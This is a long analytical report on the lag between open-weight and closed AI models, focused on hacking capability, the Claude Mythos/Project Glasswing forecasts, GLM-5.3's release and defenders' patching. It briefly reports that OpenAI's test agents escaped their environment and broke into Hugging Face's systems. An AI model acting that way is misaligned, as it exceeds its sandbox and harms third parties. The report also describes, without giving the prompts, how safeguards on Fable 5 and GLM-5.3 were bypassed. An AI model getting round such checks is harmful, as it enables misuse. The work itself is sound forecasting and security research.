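The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator of AI models. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

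CAISI borrows its scoring method from school testing. It assumes that each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. This works even when the models have not all taken the same tests. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's chance of succeeding at a task from one in two to about ten in eleven.

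Others who looked at the same model got much shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the public Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released only two months before, and Claude Opus 4.8.

CAISI's results suggest why these answers differ. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 solved 75% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that requires models to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but can hardly do so for a test it has never seen. PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for strong models to pull ahead, so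 tuning may not explain all of the wider gap. The models all scored above 95% on mathematics contests, so those scores no longer show which model is stronger.

In April 2026 CAISI estimated that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's estimates of the lag are longer than most, and they are probably the better guide for forecasting dangerous capabilities, since an attacker gains nothing from a model's skill at familiar tests.

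### Whether the lag is shrinking

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that downloadable models' average lag behind closed ones on 18 separate benchmarks stayed almost flat at just under five months over the whole period. The partly joking title gives the date on which the lag would reach zero if the trend line in a chart that circulated in mid-2026 continued. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another index from the same company.

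Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task they can complete, measured in the working time a human would need. It uses data from METR, which estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% success rate. Open models reached a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At those rates, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5), and open models would catch up in about 11 months. Dborin distrusted this kind of extrapolation, and the same reasons for distrust apply here.

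| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
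| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Dborin | Average over 18 benchmarks | To June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Estimates of the lag range from three to eight months with no clear trend, and they depend more on the choice of test and rule than on the year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against using one set of benchmarks for all the estimates, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era of models. It also points out that almost nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for paid work, while Kimi K3, the open model Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, can do many of the programming tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. An open model four months behind closed models in 2026 is therefore much more useful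 than one equally far behind was in 2024, and presumably more dangerous.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reports six to seven months for hacking. A forecast about one dangerous capability should use the lag for that capability if it has been measured.

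### How followers catch up

Gokaslan and Cohen worked from a published method. Frontier developers have since become more secretive, but competitors can still learn a lot from knowing that something works. OpenAI said it had trained o1-preview using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed, but it did not explain how. DeepSeek worked out its own training method within months and published it with R1's weights, so later developers had less to discover.

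Followers can also buy from the leaders' suppliers. Much recent training uses "environments", which are sets of practice tasks with automatically checked answers. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which a few American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and trailing companies, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Lambert expects open models to struggle more as the frontier moves into fields such as law and accounting, where training data are more often private than in programming.

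A developer can also copy some of a stronger closed model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the replies. The owner keeps the weights, but every reply reveals some of the model's capabilities, much as each use of an NSA tool gave its target a chance to record the tool. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, and can copy only what the stronger model's replies show. The owner can also look for suspicious accounts and close them.

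Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In November, a joint congressional report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that month that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lambert had argued in April that the attention to distillation leads people to overlook the training environments. Outsiders cannot easily settle some of this disagreement, because only the companies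 know what went into their training data. The question matters in practice because a closed developer can do something about distillation but very little about a rival's own research.

Theft would be quicker than any of these, because the thief would get the frontier model itself, with no lag and no training run. Bengio and colleagues noted that no theft of a frontier model's weights had come to light by the end of 2025. The open–closed lags measured so far can be explained without one. The LLaMA leak is the nearest case, but it began with weights that Meta itself had shared.

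A developer still has to decide to publish a model's weights. Moonshot's reasons seem to have been partly practical. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had used up its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). If other companies host the model, it can spread further than Moonshot's hardware would allow. The House Homeland Security Committee sees such releases as part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. Both explanations could be true, and American companies publish weights too. Meta did so for years, and Amazon released Ergo's on 1 December 2026.

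### What cheaper training would do alone

Pilz, Heim and Brown's access effect, the falling cost of a fixed capability, is the one channel that would remain if every follower worked in isolation and nobody published anything. Suppose a capability costs *C* to train today, an actor has a budget *B*, and the cost falls at a continuous rate *g* per year. After *t* years the cost is *C*e^(−*gt*). Setting this equal to *B* gives the waiting time:

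*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / *g*

Because of the performance effect, the largest investors will have built something better by then, so a smaller actor may never catch up. The formula gives only the time until that actor has a particular capability.

Epoch's data allow a rough estimate of *g*. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Two years later, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B scored 130.7 with 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The computing needed therefore fell ninefold in two years, or about threefold a year, which gives a *g* of 1.1. A more recent pair of models gives a much faster rate. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 (December 2025) outscored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) with between a seventh and an eighth of the computing. That is a fall of about elevenfold a year, or a *g* of 2.4.

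Both rates are rough. Epoch has to estimate the figures for closed models, other pairs would give other rates, and counting operations leaves out the falling price of chips. The faster rate may also partly reflect companies training on a stronger model's answers, since their totals do not include the computing that produced the stronger model.

The table applies the formula to a capability that costs $1 billion to train, a round number chosen for the example.

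| Budget | Wait if costs fall threefold a year | Wait if costs fall elevenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 8 months | 3.5 months |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 2.9 years |

If an actor's budget grows at rate *b* during the wait, the denominator becomes *g* + *b*. At the slower rate for *g*, a company that starts with $100 million and doubles its spending every year waits 1.3 years instead of 2.1. A group with $1 million would still wait for years.

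Open models have arrived after three to eight months. For the formula to give four months, a follower would need 69% of the leader's budget at the slower rate of decline, or 45% at the faster one. Followers seem to spend far less than that on training. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The formula would put Kimi K2.5 between one and 2.2 years behind, but Moonshot released it less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored within two points of GPT-5. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio could be well off, but a gap this large suggests that followers save a great deal by learning from the leaders in the ways described above.

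A small group does not have to train a model. It can wait until a company with far more money catches up and publishes its weights, then download them. One such company, Z.ai, was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI. A group with $1 million, or with no money, therefore has the same lag as the fastest company that publishes its weights.

This makes the oversight window depend heavily on a few companies' decisions, which can change. Alibaba has published the weights of many models but offered its larger Qwen3-Max only through its own service, and the House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers have started trying to make money from their open models. If the leading followers all stopped publishing, the years in the table would matter again for small groups, though not for the followers themselves.

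### Downloading a model and running it

The largest open models do not fit on a home computer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, one of the types that CAISI used to run GLM-5.2. A high-end consumer graphics card has around 32 gigabytes of memory.

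Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take longer to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch found that they matched frontier performance within a year, so the lag for someone working unobserved on their own computer was closer to a year than to four months. But cloud companies rent out large chips by the hour, and other companies host open models for anyone who pays. A host can watch for abuse and close accounts, as a closed developer can, but its customers can move to another host or run the model on rented chips.

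CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. This applies even to GLM-5.2, which resisted most of the publicly known prompts for getting round its refusals. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' protections to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the protections on. For a request that a closed model would refuse, the best usable model may therefore already be an open one, however far its scores lag behind.

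### Practised tests and unreleased models

Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models may be too short. First, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Second, leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so the best models in the index may be less capable than the best that exist.

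Other observers share the first suspicion. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found Kimi K3 brittle despite its exceptionally strong scores, and suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to the tests in ways that hurt its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. Lambert, who has no such stake, also assumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks. He names two unusual tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, on which open models were very far behind in April 2026, and adds that people who use the models can notice a lack of robustness. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute the Chinese developers' standing to test preparation alone. He calls their models genuinely strong and notes that they do unexpectedly well on many other benchmarks. CAISI estimated a lag of six months for GLM-5.2, compared with 3.4 months on a public index, which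 gives some idea of how much public benchmarks understate the lag. Correcting for a difference of months does not extend the lag to the several years that the cost formula gives for small groups.

The effect of unreleased models is harder to estimate. OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, in April 2025, though the released version may not have been the one it had announced. Counting the lag from the announcement instead of the release would add nearly four months, as much as the whole average lag in early 2026. Outsiders have no date to count from for models that a laboratory never mentions.

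The oversight window includes the time a developer spends testing a model in private, but this time lengthens the adaptation buffer only if the developer tells somebody what the model can do. A laboratory that tests a model privately for four months has four more months of control over it, but software companies and hospitals cannot prepare for an ability they have not heard of.

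## Claude Mythos and the spread of advanced hacking ability in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), often without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes some of what it found. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

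Anthropic restricted the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to search their own systems. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so the oversight window had already opened by then.

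Anthropic also publicly forecast how long others would take to catch up with Claude Mythos. OpenAI gave no such estimate for GPT-4 or o1, and the NSA couldn't have published one for EternalBlue without revealing that it existed.

### The forecasts of April, May and June

Anthropic gave no date in its first forecast, writing in the April announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it was only slightly more specific, predicting that many companies would "soon" develop equally capable models.

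Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, forecast that "within 6 to 12 months" "many other AI companies will have Mythos-class models", and warned that those companies "could release them without safeguards that prevent misuse". The forecast period runs from 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 if counted from publication, as the wording implies, but starts on 7 October 2026 if counted from the April announcement.

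The forecast is ambiguous because Anthropic did not define "Mythos-class" or say how many companies count as "many". It also counts companies that have such a model even if they don't release it. The forecast could therefore come true while the oversight window is still open, or fail even though a single open-weight release has closed it.

On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

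### OpenAI's GPT-5.5

The first competitor seemed to catch up almost at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks. Because GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe, some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the confusion to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks, so those tests could not show how far apart the models were.

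Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). By this measure OpenAI had not caught up with Anthropic in April, though the intervals overlap.

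### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The company had also just launched Fable 5, a general-use model with safeguards against hacking requests. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly separate Americans from everyone else. Its other models stayed available.

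A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but using one to cut off all foreigners was unprecedented.

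The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it said, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government kept its reasons private, so outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the evidence.

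On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. The whole directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then. Anthropic planned to restore access the next day.

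The directive shows most clearly so far how fast a government can withdraw a closed model. On the day it received the directive, Anthropic announced the shutdown of a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Four days into the suspension, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no directive could have recalled once they were public.

### A lag of four to seven months in July

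Early reactions to GLM-5.2 suggested that open models had nearly caught up in hacking too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had each found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks or discovering vulnerabilities.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a wider set of tests and found a longer lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as working out what a program does without its source code. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

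At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out an attack from beginning to end. One test used a company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. At first GLM-5.2 also kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6, but it stalled at step 11. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping track of a long task.

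These two comparisons for GLM-5.2 give the range of 4 to 7 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in the company network test was longer, because it did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it was new. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag probably shrank, but the earlier figures come from unpublished internal tests and the later ones from only two models. The Decoder reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a similar lag, with open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones on 291 tasks. The length of task that the best models could handle was also doubling every 5.7 months, so closed models could do tasks about twice as long as open ones.

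AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company. A maximum-length attempt in a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but the open models were much cheaper, at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can tolerate many failures, as EternalBlue's users could, may accept a weaker model at those prices.

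### GLM-5.3 and its delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. This arrangement resembled Project Glasswing, except that it had an end date. One observer told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

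The weights were still unavailable on 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the open-weight model's release to August, so Z.ai seems to have kept roughly to its schedule, which implied a release on 28 August.

Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai conceded it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

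*GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, says that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the initial and usually most expensive stage. Under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability", the page says that hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model on hacking exercises, although "emergent" may suggest that the ability arose by accident.

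The unchanged base model matters more for forecasting. Z.ai had published the starting point for GLM-5.3 in June, so a group with enough computing power, skill and suitable exercises could in principle have made similar improvements itself without waiting for August.

### A slightly higher score than Mythos 5

Z.ai reported a score of 84.5 for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compared this with 83.8 for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 is far behind on two other benchmarks in the same list.

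| Model | CyberGym (score) | ExploitBench (score) | ExploitGym (tasks solved, six-hour limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 120 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 130 |
| "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" | 83.8 | 78.0 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 293 |

CyberGym gives a model the description of a known flaw and asks for an input that crashes the program. A crash confirms that something is wrong with the code, but breaking into a system takes much more. Noze notes that the benchmark's paper reports 759 crashes, which yielded only 9 confirmed new vulnerabilities after human review. Epoch considers the test essentially saturated. A lead of 0.7 points on it is weak evidence of which model is better at hacking.

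ExploitBench and ExploitGym test an attacker's next step, exploiting a flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage of an exploit. ExploitGym uses nearly 900 flaws in various programs and counts only complete successes. GLM-5.3 got 70% of the rival's score on ExploitBench and solved about half as many tasks on ExploitGym.

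It is also unclear which model that rival is. Z.ai's table lists it as "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" and Axios calls it Fable 5, but eWeek calls it Mythos 5. "Fallback" may mean that another model answered some of the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. If so, the table could understate what Anthropic's strongest model can do.

Z.ai tested its own model and chose the settings, such as unlimited time on CyberGym. There is some reason to trust its ExploitBench figures, because CAISI separately measured 32% for Kimi K3, almost exactly Z.ai's number. On 16 October, Epoch AI's independent estimate put GLM-5.3 ahead of all other open-weight models on its hacking index, but at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so closed models had reached that level by January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

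Anthropic itself described the spread as further along. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recalled the company's aim of giving defenders a head start before attackers had similarly capable models, and added that "those models have now arrived". They reported that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got them past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and none of those techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was in effect judging its own forecast, so the comparison with Claude needs some caution.

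Both descriptions can be right. Anthropic was writing about the kind of work GLM-5.3 can do, which includes the kind that had made Mythos Preview notable. Epoch was measuring how well GLM-5.3 does that work, and it was still behind.

### When the leader jumps ahead

AISI warned that the lag of 4 to 7 months it measured for open models did not predict whether future open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A lag measured while everyone improves steadily can understate how long followers take to match a model far above the trend.

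Suppose that the closed frontier improves along a straight line and open models follow the same line *L* months later. A closed developer then releases a model that is *J* months ahead of the line. Open models first need *J* months of ordinary progress to cover the jump, on top of their usual lag:

wait = *L* + *J*

With AISI's 4 to 7 months for *L* and Epoch's estimates for *J*, counted from April 2026, the formula gives these dates:

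| Model to match | Months ahead of trend | Wait | Expected match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model on the trend | 0 | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7–10 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, low estimate | 3 | 7–10 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, central estimate | 7 | 11–14 months | March to June 2027 |
| Mythos Preview, high estimate | 13 | 17–20 months | September to December 2027 |

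Anthropic's forecast period, December 2026 to June 2027, covers most of the low and central estimates. If the high estimate is right, open-weight models will take longer than Anthropic expected.

The formula assumes that followers cannot jump too, but GLM-5.3 is evidence that they can. It scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, two months after GLM-5.2 came out and without a new base model. The time followers took to match earlier jumps by closed models also varied widely. Chinese developers took 14 months to overtake GPT-4, but DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model and matched o1-preview in 130 days. The wait could be much shorter than *L* + *J* if most of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a training method that others can work out, though the formula may be about right if it comes from the model's size or computing power.

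A jump also makes the measured lag less informative. Closed models made little progress on Epoch's trend between February and April compared with the jump that followed. An open model slightly better than February's best closed model and one slightly worse than Mythos Preview would therefore match dates only weeks apart, even though the second would be a much more capable hacker. The figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 doesn't show how much of the jump it still had to cover.

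### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. On 2 June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both more capable models and much better techniques for directing them and filtering their output, so the model alone doesn't explain it.

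Greater spending is another explanation. Epoch found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for far more searching than usual, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, while its lead in exploiting them is clear.

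Finding vulnerabilities is only the first step, and Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how slowly the rest went. These are the counts as of 22 May:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
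| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic passed on 175 of the 530 unchecked, at maintainers' request, with only the model's own rating. Just 14% of the 530 had patches. Many were recent reports, and software makers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so Anthropic expected more patches soon. But it also described a shortage of people to fix bugs. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some of the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7.

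The adaptation buffer was therefore shorter in practice than the roughly 143 days between the Glasswing announcement and the likely release of GLM-5.3's weights. That period was more than twice as long as the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. But Microsoft had already written its patch when the 59 days began, while most of the flaws in the table still had to be checked and fixed after the Glasswing announcement.

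Closed models' safeguards also blocked some defenders. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios reports that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, an open model, because American models had refused to help.

### Attacks built from published fixes

A patch can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive it in an update, and attackers can study the fix to work out which flaw it repairs. Users remain exposed until the update arrives. Few attackers used to exploit this interval, called the patch gap, because doing so took expertise and time.

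Ament and colleagues at Epoch tested whether GLM-5.3 could build working Firefox exploits using only information that was public when each version came out. It succeeded for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation, so a newcomer could not have started for $1,000. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had presented as a security exercise.

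Similar attempts against Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a second flaw, which was not public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. These were experiments, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Still, the experiments weaken the idea that defenders are safe until an open model equals Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index, and it could already compromise a browser with about 200 million users. A capability may become dangerous well below the level that first alarmed its developer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat, citing an American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 in July. But Z.ai's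 figures show that Kimi K3 was considerably weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3, and the Firefox experiments came later.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship.

### Where the forecast stood in December

The forecast period opened on 2 December 2026, only three days ago, so any result is provisional. OpenAI has clearly caught up with Mythos Preview. By August, according to Z.ai's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Anthropic's newer model on ExploitBench and beat it on ExploitGym. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the blog jyn.dev. Whether Z.ai has also caught up is disputed. One or two companies is fewer than the "many other AI companies" Anthropic forecast, but the forecast period runs until June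 2027.

The part of the forecast about safeguards came true early. Anthropic had forecast a wait of 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3's weights were released about 87 days later. Anyone could then use a model that builds exploits on its own and has safeguards that simple techniques defeat. Its Hugging Face page shows over 410,000 downloads in a month. The oversight window has closed for autonomous exploit-building of this standard. It lasted somewhat less than five months if it opened with the Glasswing announcement, or about a month longer if it opened when partners first used Claude Mythos.

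Whether open models have matched the full ability of Mythos Preview depends largely on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November. Before the release, Ament and colleagues noted that early benchmark results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at hacking. If it does match Mythos Preview, open models took about seven months, the low end of what the jump formula predicts. If it does not, open models had gone eight months without matching Mythos Preview by 5 December.

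Meanwhile, Anthropic has widened access to its closed models. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer of the usual blocks on hacking requests. The models include Mythos 5.1, a successor to the one Anthropic withheld in April.

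## Generative AI use across countries since 2022

Anthropic tried to restrict Claude Mythos to a small group of users, but companies that sell chatbots want as many customers as they can get. OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank working paper by Liu and Wang (2024), estimates that over 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch came from the United States. The American share fell to 25% within a month and then settled at about 20%.

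The American share fell because use grew faster elsewhere, though American use also kept growing. Worldwide visits rose from zero to 2.5 billion a month by May 2023. Liu and Wang found that by the end of March 2024, 16 months after its launch, ChatGPT had received traffic from 209 of 218 economies. The other nine, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea, had no data, so some people there may have used it too.

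Most countries had users long before Liu and Wang checked, sixteen months after the launch. A few visits hardly count as real use, but within six months middle-income countries supplied more of the traffic than high-income ones. This suggests that the adoption lag for generative AI was months at most in many countries. Using a different method, Fink and colleagues estimate average lags of 6 years for the internet and 2 years for 4G.

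### Why it arrived everywhere at once

Unlike 4G, which required an operator to build masts before a country could use it, ChatGPT ran on remote servers that people could reach with computers and phones they already had. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes AI as resting on three earlier technologies: electricity, connectivity and computing.

Language was less of a barrier than it might have been because the same model could answer in many languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users. But Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text to train on, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

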